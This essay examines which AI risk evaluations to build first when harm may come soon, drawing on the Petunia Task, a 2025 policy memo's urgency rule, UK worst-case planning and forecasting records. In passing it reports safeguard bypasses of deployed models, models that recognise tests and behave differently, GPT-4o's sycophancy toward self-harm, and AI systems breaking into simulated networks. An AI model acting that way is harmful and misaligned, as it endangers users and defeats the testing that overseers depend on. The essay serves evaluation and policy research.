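# Which AI risk evaluations to build first when harm may come soon and no adequate test exists

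## What an AI risk evaluation is and what the urgency rule says

An AI risk evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, used to judge whether it could cause a particular harm. Some are sets of questions with a marking scheme. Others put the system in a simulated company network to see whether it can break into protected machines, or compare people who do a task with the system's help to people who have only the internet. AI companies test their own models, and private testing organisations and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also test them. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

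Building a test for an AI risk can take months. The urgency rule comes from *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) and applies when a risk could plausibly lead to harm soon and no adequate or established evaluation exists. Under this rule, speed should count for more than it otherwise would, and whoever can build the test fastest should build it.

### Building an evaluation

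*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a harmless example of an AI risk evaluation, the Petunia Task, which they designed at AISI. A language model has to write laboratory instructions for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. A good answer puts the gene in the chloroplast, a compartment of the plant cell whose small genome is inherited through the maternal line and so does not travel in pollen. A model that can talk a person through demanding laboratory work like this might also talk someone through dangerous work, which would be risky to test directly. For such cases, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends stand-in tasks, provided that experts check that the stand-in tracks the dangerous ability.

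Building an evaluation starts with a model of the risk. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, by Irregular, a security company that builds tests for governments and AI organisations, recommends first naming the decision that the test will inform, such as whether a company should release a model. The next step is threat modelling, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a structured process for mapping how AI-related risks may materialise. Irregular narrows each threat to a scenario with an actor, a target and a time frame. In one of its examples, a talented developer uses a language model to write ransomware quickly and sells it to several criminal groups.

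*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates this step with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the harmful outcome, and its height is how hard that outcome is for a given actor to reach, not how bad it would be. The rungs of the ladder are the actor's money, skill and equipment, and AI can add missing ones. The same model might therefore change little for a state laboratory that can already reach the gate but a great deal for an amateur who is two rungs short.

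Next, the developer turns the risk into a testable question. Most threats require several abilities at once. Irregular recommends starting with the few that form a bottleneck or make the biggest difference, then setting a threshold for each at the level where the ability becomes dangerous. Experts should be able to agree from the results whether a model has crossed that threshold. Disagreements about the threshold do less damage during design than after the scores are in. For the petunias, the question was whether a model could give workable instructions for a long procedure. The threshold was 5 points out of 10, and an answer that scores lower lacks something essential.

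The most direct test of the petunia question would be a human uplift study, in which one group of people works with the model and another with only the internet, sometimes for weeks. AISI has run several and found them slow and expensive. Pencharz and colleagues wanted a test they could run on every new model, so they settled for written instructions and chose tasks that would take a human expert several hours to answer perfectly. They acknowledged that nobody knows how well a good written plan predicts success in the lab, where experiments fail and someone has to work out why.

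A model's first answer often doesn't show all it can do, so developers also choose elicitation methods, the ways of drawing out its full ability. AISI lists better prompts, extra training, software tools and the removal of safeguards. In the Petunia Task, the models worked alone, with web search, or with a set of relevant papers, and in some runs a second copy of the model criticised the draft before the final answer. Outside information of any kind made little difference to o1-preview, but the supplied papers raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for likely success by 30%, so a tester who left them out would have underrated Claude. How much effort to put into elicitation depends on the assumed attacker, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues for deciding this in advance and matching the effort to that attacker's skill. Elicitation can also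 overstate a model's ability if testers tune their prompts on the tasks they later score.

Scoring an essay-length answer is harder than marking a multiple-choice question. Domain experts wrote a 0-to-10 rubric for the petunias, in which each score added to the requirements of the one below it. A language model then graded each answer ten times, and the team reported the median.

The last step is validation, which the Petunia Task illustrates well. The automatic grader judged 86% of o1-preview's answers feasible. When human experts regraded a small sample of passing answers from several models, they marked down more than 70% of them. The grader had often accepted answers that named only a generic vector (the DNA carrier that brings the gene into the cell), although the rubric required the specific one. The sample was small, and because it contained only passing answers, it could not reveal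 good answers that the grader had wrongly failed. Still, anyone who accepted the 86% figure would have greatly overestimated the model. The remedy is to revise the rubric and repeat the check. Pencharz and colleagues report that this took several rounds and that little of the effort carried over to new tasks.

Validation is also the step a hurried developer can most easily drop, because the test still produces scores without it. The later stages of building a test may be weaker even when developers aren't rushed. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?*, a Stanford study that scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, found most of them strongest in design and weakest in implementation.

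### Who builds, who runs, who interprets

Developing an evaluation, running it and interpreting the result are separate jobs that different people can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, covers only how to run existing tests and explicitly excludes building them and interpreting their results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also puts analysis and reporting in a separate part, after running the tests.

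A recent case shows the division of labour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says that AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture and then advised British organisations on how to interpret the result.

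The case also shows why the boundaries blur. The network had automated defences but no human or AI team responding to the intrusion, and an error in a router's settings let the models reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines, a step the designers had meant to require. The score shows neither of these facts. Thurnherr and colleagues note that reading a result accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test came about. For example, AISI's earlier *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. That figure assumes a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task. The testers imposed the cap to keep results comparable over time, and they say it leads to underestimates of what the strongest models can do.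 With the cap lifted, the newest models succeeded so often that the testers could not produce an estimate.

Developing a test and running it are also hard to separate because both require access to the model. Elicitation by hand often takes many rounds of trial with one particular model, so the method's designer needs roughly the same access as the person who will run the test.

Interpreting results also takes specialist work, because a score is not itself an estimate of harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts translate benchmark results into changes in quantities such as an attack's chance of success, and a simulation combines these into an overall risk. The experts can only translate what the test measured, so the evaluation developer indirectly influences every later judgement. At present, the companies under test hold much of that influence. *Key Institutional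 Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes frontier AI companies as largely controlling what gets assessed, who does the testing and how to read the results.

### The 2025 memo

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy memo by Thurnherr and fourteen colleagues dated 14 January 2025, covers the first of the three jobs. It builds on Stein and colleagues' *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), which drew on nine auditing regimes in other high-risk industries and recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical AI testing. Thurnherr and colleagues consider who should create the tests rather than who should run them, and add proposals for a market in which more organisations could create them.

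They distinguish four ways to build an evaluation. A government institute can build it alone, which suits classified material but uses a lot of public resources. The institute can also contract outside experts to build it jointly, which takes work to coordinate. Public bodies, foundations or AI companies can fund third parties to work independently, which allows experimentation but makes quality harder to control. Finally, an AI company can build the evaluation itself. It has the expertise and access to the model, but also an obvious interest in a favourable result.

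The memo offers criteria for choosing among these, nine according to its abstract but eight as numbered in its text. Four concern the risk: the expertise it requires, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the evaluation, and how strongly the developer's incentives favour preventing the harm. The other four concern the method: access to the model, cost, technical skill, and how easily outsiders can verify that the finished test works.

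### The urgency rule as an argument

Urgency takes up two sentences and a footnote. Set out as an argument, the core is short:

- **Premise 1.** A reasonable worst-case scenario for the risk area includes near-term harm.
- **Premise 2.** No adequate or established evaluation is available yet.
- **Conclusion.** Developing an evaluation quickly gains importance relative to other factors, so the quickest actor, or combination of actors, should develop it.

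A reasonable worst-case scenario is the worst plausible form a risk could take, leaving aside highly unlikely extremes. The first premise therefore requires showing only that the harm is part of a bad case worth planning for, not that it is probable.

The second premise is less clear than it looks, because "adequate" and "established" are different properties. A widely used test can still provide little information about the risk. Read strictly, the premise fails if either kind of test exists, so a popular but uninformative benchmark would be enough to stop the rule from applying. This can hardly be the intention, since the reason for hurrying is that decision-makers lack information they need, and such a benchmark does not provide it.

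The conclusion claims both that speed becomes more important and that the quickest actor should do the work. The first claim is compatible with expertise or independence still mattering more. The second follows from it only if speed has become important enough to outweigh everything else, and Thurnherr and colleagues do not argue for that. They soften the second claim elsewhere, in a selection procedure where they select first for capability and only then for who would be fastest at building an *effective* evaluation. The argument also assumes that someone would act on an earlier result, since finishing a test sooner gains nothing if no decision depends on it.

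The expected length of development might also affect urgency. The footnote gives the example of an evaluation that would take years, where starting as soon as possible might be important. Suppose one harm is three years away and its test takes thirty months to build, while another is a year away and its test takes one month. Work on the first test must start within six months and work on the second within eleven, so the more distant harm has the more urgent evaluation. Urgency therefore depends on more than how soon the harm may come. This is in tension with the first premise, which mentions only near-term harm.

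As written, the rule determines who should build an evaluation but not which evaluation to build first. It is natural to infer that urgent evaluations should come first, because it would be odd to look for the fastest developer and then let the project wait. But two urgent evaluations with different quickest developers can be built at the same time, so their order matters only if they compete for the same people, money or model access. The two premises then give no way to choose between them, because each premise is either true or false of a risk area, and both may be true of both areas. The rule also doesn't specify which test to build first when a risk area needs several.

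The urgency rule also sets no threshold of severity. The scale of a risk appears under the incentives criterion, as a reason for a larger government role. Taken literally, the urgency rule covers any near-term harm, so a chatbot that gives out wrong opening hours would satisfy the first premise as well as one that helps someone attack a hospital. The rule addresses likelihood only through the word "reasonable" and gives no figure.

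The memo's examples do not fill these gaps. Its appendix works through three evaluations, two on biological weapons and one on cyber misuse, but does not rate the urgency of any of them. In another example, on biological risk, the memo makes the choice of developer depend partly on how urgent decision-makers "perceive this evaluation" to be. It also says that the framework is not a "sufficiently detailed algorithm" for making all such decisions, which is fair for a short policy memo. But this leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies the framework, including what counts as "near-term", which the memo does not define in months or years. A company preparing a release for next quarter and a ministry drawing up a five-year budget could both accept the rule and still disagree about whether it applies to the same risk.

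## Choosing a reasonable worst-case scenario

The urgency rule applies only if a reasonable worst-case scenario includes near-term harm, so whether it applies depends partly on who writes that scenario and how. The term is used mainly in British civil emergency planning, where officials have a detailed method for choosing, challenging and scoring such scenarios. That method left the country badly prepared for Covid-19, and a public inquiry has since explained why.

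### How UK planners use the term

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and the 2026 edition contains 95 risks. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst-case scenario as this report did earlier, excluding "highly unlikely extremes". The aim is to prepare for more than the most likely outcome without preparing for everything imaginable. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill, though the true share could be higher or lower.

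Each risk belongs to a government department, which writes the scenario with the help of experts and estimates its likelihood and impact. Panels of people from industry, charities, local bodies and universities then challenge the result, partly to prevent groupthink. The likelihood scale has five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%, for the chance of the scenario happening within two years for malicious risks and five years for the rest. The impact scale runs from minor to catastrophic and covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services.

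The department scores the likelihood of the scenario it has written, not of the risk in general, so making a scenario more severe will usually make it less likely. But a reasonable worst case need not be very unlikely. The government gives the unknown-pathogen pandemic a 5–25% chance and the highest impact score.

In the 2019 assessment, officials left out a scenario as "highly unlikely" if its chance of happening within one to two years was below 1 in 100,000, according to *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024). In 2014 and 2016 the cut-off was 1 in 20,000 over five years, which is about the same chance per year. For deliberate attacks, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry one out and that the UK was vulnerable to it. That alternative is useful for events that have never happened, because nobody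 can measure a chance as small as 1 in 100,000 for them.

A made-up example shows how the reasonable worst case differs from the most likely case, the expected loss and the absolute worst case. Suppose a town faces these outcomes over the next two years:

| Outcome | Chance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No flood | about 90% | none |
| Minor flood | 9% | £1 million |
| Major flood | 1% | £50 million |
| Dam collapse | 1 in 200,000 | £10 billion |

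The most likely case is no flood. The expected loss, which weights each loss by its probability, is £640,000, which matches none of the four outcomes. The absolute worst case is the dam collapse. If planners use the 2019 cut-off for extremes, they exclude the dam collapse, and the major flood becomes the reasonable worst case.

Now suppose an engineer inspects the dam and raises the chance of collapse to 1 in 50,000. The expected loss rises only to £790,000, but the reasonable worst case jumps from £50 million to £10 billion. Near the cut-off, a modest disagreement about a tiny probability can change which scenario counts as the reasonable worst case. This will happen often with AI risks, because estimates for them are far less certain than those for dams.

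### What went wrong before Covid-19

Hallett found five major flaws in the UK's approach to risk assessment, and the first was its reliance on a single pandemic scenario. Planners had two scenarios for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic. The other was an outbreak of some new disease, which they assumed would stay small. The figures barely changed over three assessments:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people ill | New disease: deaths | New disease: people ill |
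|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 50% (30 million) | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 50% (32.8 million) | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019 the influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the other scenario, and no scenario had a death toll between the two. None covered a non-influenza pandemic.

The health department had based the smaller scenario entirely on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries before authorities contained it. The department's expert advisers had said a new outbreak was likely, but warned that they could not estimate how likely it was or how severe its impact would be. The figure of 200 deaths did not reflect this uncertainty.

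Hallett concluded that, after SARS and the related disease MERS, another coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable, including one on the scale of a pandemic. She rejected several departments' claim to the inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. She accepted that influenza was and still is the greatest pandemic risk, but it was a mistake to treat it as representative of all the others.

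The two scenarios also rested on opposite assumptions about the response. The influenza figures assumed no countermeasures, so planners prepared to cope with mass illness and gave little thought to preventing it. The 2019 figures for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. As a result, nobody considered a new disease that would need contact tracing on a pandemic scale.

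In a 2010 review of the response to swine flu, Deirdre Hine warned that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government to write a range of scenarios for each risk and to stop setting priorities by likelihood. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her team "did not realistically have the capacity". Her concern is fair if each scenario needs its own full assessment. But a few rough alternatives would have taken little work, and including a coronavirus pandemic among them would have exposed the gap in planning.

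Hallett recommended moving from single reasonable worst-case scenarios to a wider range of scenarios that represent different risks and different forms of each risk. She also wanted assessments to cover prevention, long-term risks, how risks combine, effects on vulnerable people and the country's actual capacity to respond.

The government accepted part of this. In its response to the inquiry (UK Government, 2025), it agreed that planning should not rest on one scenario alone and pointed out that its guidance already required departments to consider several. It still kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general emergency capabilities, and promised to pilot a method based on preparedness instead of likelihood. Work on the pilot had begun by the following summer, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025).

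In July 2026 the register still set out one reasonable worst case for each risk. The Cabinet Office reported in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission and that a review of the method is considering multiple scenarios. Any changes will take effect from 2027.

Better scenarios would not have been enough. In early 2020 all four UK governments knew that, in the reasonable worst case, the virus would infect up to 80% of the population and kill very many people. In the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett still judged their response "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". She cites evidence that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

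Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, told the Covid inquiry that the government had concentrated on how likely the reasonable worst case was and not enough on what was likely to happen (Civil Service World, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). A planning scenario is a poor substitute for a forecast once events are under way. It also doesn't commit anyone to act, so if a bad AI scenario is to speed up an evaluation, someone has to decide beforehand what accepting it will lead to, such as a budget and a start date.

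### AI in a register of events

The UK Government divides risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a discrete event, such as a fire or a terrorist attack, that calls for an emergency response. A chronic risk erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses chronic risks by a separate method. The Cabinet Office counted 26 chronic risks in its first public analysis of them, in July 2025.

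The separate method is necessary because the usual one needs an event that either happens within a set period or doesn't. AI is already gradually affecting society, so it makes little sense to ask how likely that is to happen in the next five years. In 2019 officials handled chronic risks by writing the scenario as an increase over a specified time. For AI, the scenario might be that losses from AI-assisted fraud triple within two years. Experts could estimate how likely that is and later check whether it happened.

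AI also enters the register through other risks. Whenever departments update their assessment of an acute risk, they have to show how chronic risks such as AI make it worse. The government notes, for example, that AI can automate and speed up cyber attacks and let less skilled people take part. This approach is sensible for emergency planners, who have to deal with an attack whatever tools the attacker used.

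The register is less helpful for deciding which AI evaluation to build. Suppose AI doubles the chance of a particular attack from 10% to 20%. Both figures fall in the register's 5–25% band, so the score stays the same. Even if the score did change, it would reflect the whole risk rather than the part AI adds, which is what an AI evaluation is meant to help estimate. Evaluation developers can use the register as a list of harms worth worrying about, but they have to work out AI's contribution themselves.

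The chronic label fits some AI risks badly. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's separate AI risk register covered loss of control. Loss of control is not among the new risks that the government highlighted when it published the register in July. A slow transfer of decisions to AI systems would be a chronic risk, but if an AI system suddenly escaped its operators' control and began to damage other systems, that would be a discrete event requiring an emergency response. Both are called loss of control, but they need different scenarios.

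### A novice with a chatbot

Biological weapons show how much a scenario depends on its assumptions. Suppose a person with no laboratory training wants to kill many people and asks a chatbot for help. Several steps must succeed for this to cause mass harm within two years. The chances below are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have.

| Step | Invented chance |
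|---|---|
| An untrained person makes a serious attempt | 1 in 10 |
| The person gets a capable model to help | 1 in 2 |
| The help is accurate and complete enough to follow | 1 in 5 |
| The person obtains the necessary supplies unnoticed | 1 in 10 |
| The practical work succeeds | 1 in 50 |
| The result harms many people | 1 in 10 |

These chances multiply to 1 in 500,000, which is below the 2019 cut-off. If the chance of practical success is 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 50, the total becomes 1 in 50,000 and the scenario counts as reasonable. A less ambitious scenario can also qualify. If the attacker harms a handful of people instead of a great many, and the last of these chances rises to 1 in 2, the total is 1 in 100,000, which just meets the cut-off.

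Some of these assumptions have much better support than others, and the evidence is strongest for access to a capable model. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, reports that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological abilities. In one competition, participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. Some developers are also close to releasing similarly capable models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter. An estimate of 1 in 2 for this step may well be too low.

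The Singapore Consensus cites research in which leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. Several developers say that their evaluations no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. This doesn't show that the risk is high, but it makes this step hard to dismiss as extreme.

Much less is known about the practical work. As with the petunia test, a good written plan may not lead to success in the laboratory, because a plan can't teach a novice everything the work requires. Experts can also easily misjudge this step if they consider it on its own. A model that writes an excellent plan can probably also help when something fails, so success at the third step should raise the estimate for the fifth.

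A human uplift study would test the assumption that decides whether the scenario is reasonable. If decision-makers demand good evidence for that assumption before they call the scenario reasonable, they will never have grounds to hurry the study. In 2019 UK officials set aside some risks because there was too little evidence to assess them. That may be tolerable in a national register with dozens of other risks to plan for, but the same practice would exclude from the urgency rule the very cases in which a test is missing.

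Accepting every untested assumption would be no better, since almost any scenario would then pass. A workable compromise is for planners to ask for evidence for the steps they can check without the missing test, such as whether capable models are available and whether anyone has shown an interest in such attacks. For the untested step, they could use the highest estimate that informed experts will defend. The outside panels that challenge the UK's scenarios would be well suited to debating that estimate.

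The scenario's author also has to state which defences are in place. A novice using a company's chatbot faces refusals, monitoring and perhaps a closed account, while one using an altered open-weight model faces none of these. Leaving this unstated would repeat the confusion in the UK's disease planning, where one scenario included countermeasures and the other did not.

The novice should not be the only biological scenario. A trained biologist working alone already has practical skills and may need help with just one difficult problem. Testing whether beginners can follow instructions would reveal little about the help an AI could give that biologist, much as a plan for influenza did little for a coronavirus. Comparing two or three scenarios with different attackers would show which abilities matter in all of them. A test of a shared ability is more likely to remain useful if one scenario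 turns out to be wrong.

### Why the worst test result is not the worst case

Bengio and colleagues caution that the worst behaviour found in existing tests is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm. One instance of dangerous help shows that a model can give at least that much, but testers who find none may have asked the wrong questions.

If a model gives no dangerous answer in 1,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 dangerous answers in a million similar conversations. That estimate assumes the trials resemble real use, but an attacker will look for requests that work. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

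In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect how strongly GPT-4o tended to flatter and agree with users, and the model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Testers can reduce such failures by removing a model's refusals, giving it tools or slightly modifying its internal workings. But Bengio and colleagues conclude that established methods cannot estimate a model's worst-case risks with high confidence.

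A single dangerous test result can be enough to make a scenario plausible. If testers find nothing dangerous, the scenario becomes less likely, but how much less depends on how hard they looked and whether they looked in the right places. To rule the scenario out, planners would usually also need evidence from outside the model, for example that suppliers reliably stop suspicious orders or that novices still fail at the practical work even with the best available help.

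## When a harm counts as near-term

A single AI risk has at least four dates, so "near-term" can't be defined by a number of months alone. The ability date is when a system can first do the dangerous thing. The availability date is when many people can get such a system, for instance by downloading it. The harm date is when someone gets hurt. The decision date is the last day when someone can make a decision that would prevent the harm.

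### Four dates for one harm

A dangerous ability can exist for months or years before most attackers can use it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held back Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from February to June 2026. Most attackers could not use those abilities during that time.

The decision date matters most, as a hypothetical example shows. A company has just trained a model that can break into a hospital's network without human help, but nobody has tested it for this ability yet.

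| Event | Months from now |
|---|---|
| The company's model has the ability | 0 |
| Last chance to approve repairs to hospital networks | 2 |
| A downloadable model has the same ability | 11 |
| Criminals use that model to shut down a hospital | 14 |

The repairs take nine months, so the health ministry has to approve them by month 2 for hospitals to be ready for the downloadable model. Suppose a test of the ability takes five months to build. The result arrives nine months before the harm but three months after the ministry's deadline. If the ministry counts only harm within a year as near-term, it won't hurry, even though its deadline is two months away.

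An evaluation therefore has to be ready by the decision date. Sometimes working out this date requires forecasting the others, as in the example, where the ministry's deadline depends on when the downloadable model appears. But people set many decision dates themselves. A company that plans to release a model in April knows when it must choose the safeguards, even if it has no idea when anyone might misuse the model. If it plans to publish the model's weights, the decision date is the day of publication at the latest, since it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

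Most harms also involve several decisions, so a test that misses the ministry's deadline might still help a hospital decide in month 12 which machines to disconnect from the internet.

### How long the planning period should be

Institutions plan for risks over different periods. The UK Government looks two years ahead for malicious risks, instead of five, because these can change much more quickly. This is a good reason not to trust an old estimate, but it doesn't mean preparation for an attack can start later.

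For AI, the two periods would give an odd result. A disaster that might happen three years from now would count as near-term if a model caused it by malfunctioning, but not if a terrorist used the model to cause it.

The length of the period also affects how likely a scenario looks. A constant 2% chance per year comes to about 4% over two years and almost 10% over five, and these totals fall in different bands on the UK's likelihood scale. A probability cut-off for a reasonable worst case therefore has to specify the period it covers.

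Some forecasts cover when abilities will emerge rather than when harm will occur. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation, consulted 21 experts in late 2025 for its *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, which predicts the abilities that will emerge from combining AI and biology over the following three years. An ability that emerges within three years may cause harm much later or never, so this period is not comparable with the UK's two-year period for attacks.

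The right period will vary by risk, but for the urgency rule it should at least cover the time needed to build the test and act on the result. In the hospital example that takes fourteen months, so a ministry that looked only one year ahead would always start too late.

### Urgency by type of situation

Planners can also judge urgency without a fixed period. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from an international organisation based in Beijing, makes urgency depend on how often harm already occurs, how fast similar harm can spread and how much time remains to intervene. The potential consequences are a separate matter and depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Combining the two gives four types of situation:

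| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly localised | Contain the harm quickly through reporting, coordination and warnings |
| Lower | Widespread, building up gradually | Monitor over the long term and adjust how people use AI |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test for dangerous abilities before deployment and keep ways to intervene |
| Lower | Fairly localised and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

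Fraud with cloned voices is urgent because other criminals can copy the method quickly, but it is fairly localised because each call cheats one person or firm. Effects on employment build up gradually. The World Internet Conference cites Bank of Korea research that found employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of the lost jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. The researchers could not isolate AI's effect, which is one reason to keep monitoring. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would be both urgent and hard to reverse. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours needs only routine management.

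This scheme improves on the urgency rule by including severity. It also shows that urgency alone is not a reason to build a new test, because quick containment may do more good. It gives priority to dangerous-capability tests before deployment in only one of the four situations.

The weakness of the World Internet Conference's scheme is its definition of urgency, which combines current harm, speed of spread and the time left to intervene. It sets no numerical thresholds and does not explain what to do when the three conflict. Voice fraud already has many victims, and measures against it will still be useful next year. AI-assisted pandemics have had no victims so far, but the chance to keep a dangerous model out of circulation may end on the day a company publishes its weights. A planner who averaged the three factors could easily rank the fraud higher. Evaluations should be prioritized by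 the time left to intervene, because it is the factor most closely tied to the decision date. Current harm and speed of spread are useful mainly as evidence of how much time is left.

### How well experts forecast dangerous abilities

All of this requires forecasts, and the record so far is poor. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for thirteen hypothetical AI abilities and with various safeguards.

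The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone relying on the typical forecast would have placed the ability beyond even the UK's five-year period.

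The experts' median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to get around and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Such a law takes time to pass and enforce, so the decision date comes well before the ability spreads.

A later survey found errors in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

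| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% complete all three tasks | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% complete all three tasks | 5.2% |

The results amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the AI group, while the superforecasters expected 16%.

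AI passed a demanding written test years earlier than experts expected, but it helped beginners in the laboratory much less than the experts had predicted. The date when AI gains an ability therefore means little unless planners specify the test used to determine it. The laboratory result also offers little reassurance now, because today's models are far stronger than those of mid-2025.

Forecasts of harm are even harder to check. The experts in the earlier survey said the risk would rise to 1.5% if an AI matched the virologists. The later survey took place after o3 had done so, but its forecasters again gave a median risk of 0.3% for 2028. The comparison is loose because the two groups differed and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, when a warning sign appears, experts may not raise their estimates as much as they said they would. After learning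 the trial's result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their median to 0.2%.

### Why a date needs revising

Forecasts of hacking ability have gone out of date even faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete, measured by the time human experts need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend.

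Such revisions can move a date by more than a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was at 16-minute tasks, and reaching eight-hour tasks from there takes almost five doublings. That would take 39 months if each doubling took eight months, or 23 months if each took 4.7. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI cautions that its data cannot show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how it would perform against defended real-world systems. More recent results come from the institute's simulated networks. In the spring, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the undefended network called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By 1 December two OpenAI models were reliably breaking into the harder network described earlier, despite its automated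 defences.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests of this kind exaggerate practical progress. He cites OpenAI's data on work inside the company, where the length of tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. This fits the laboratory trial and is a good reason to expect harm later than a test score suggests, but it is a weaker reason to postpone a decision about hacking, because an attacker can pick the tasks AI does well and needs to succeed only once.

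The general pace of AI progress can also change. One measure of it is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had just published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

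OpenAI's models began to answer long-standing mathematical questions at a loss of about 0.76. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old pace, but less than five months at the new one. OpenAI published these figures only in November 2026, so a planner outside the company who set a date in June could not have used them.

The loss curve doesn't show which test to build first. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68 but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

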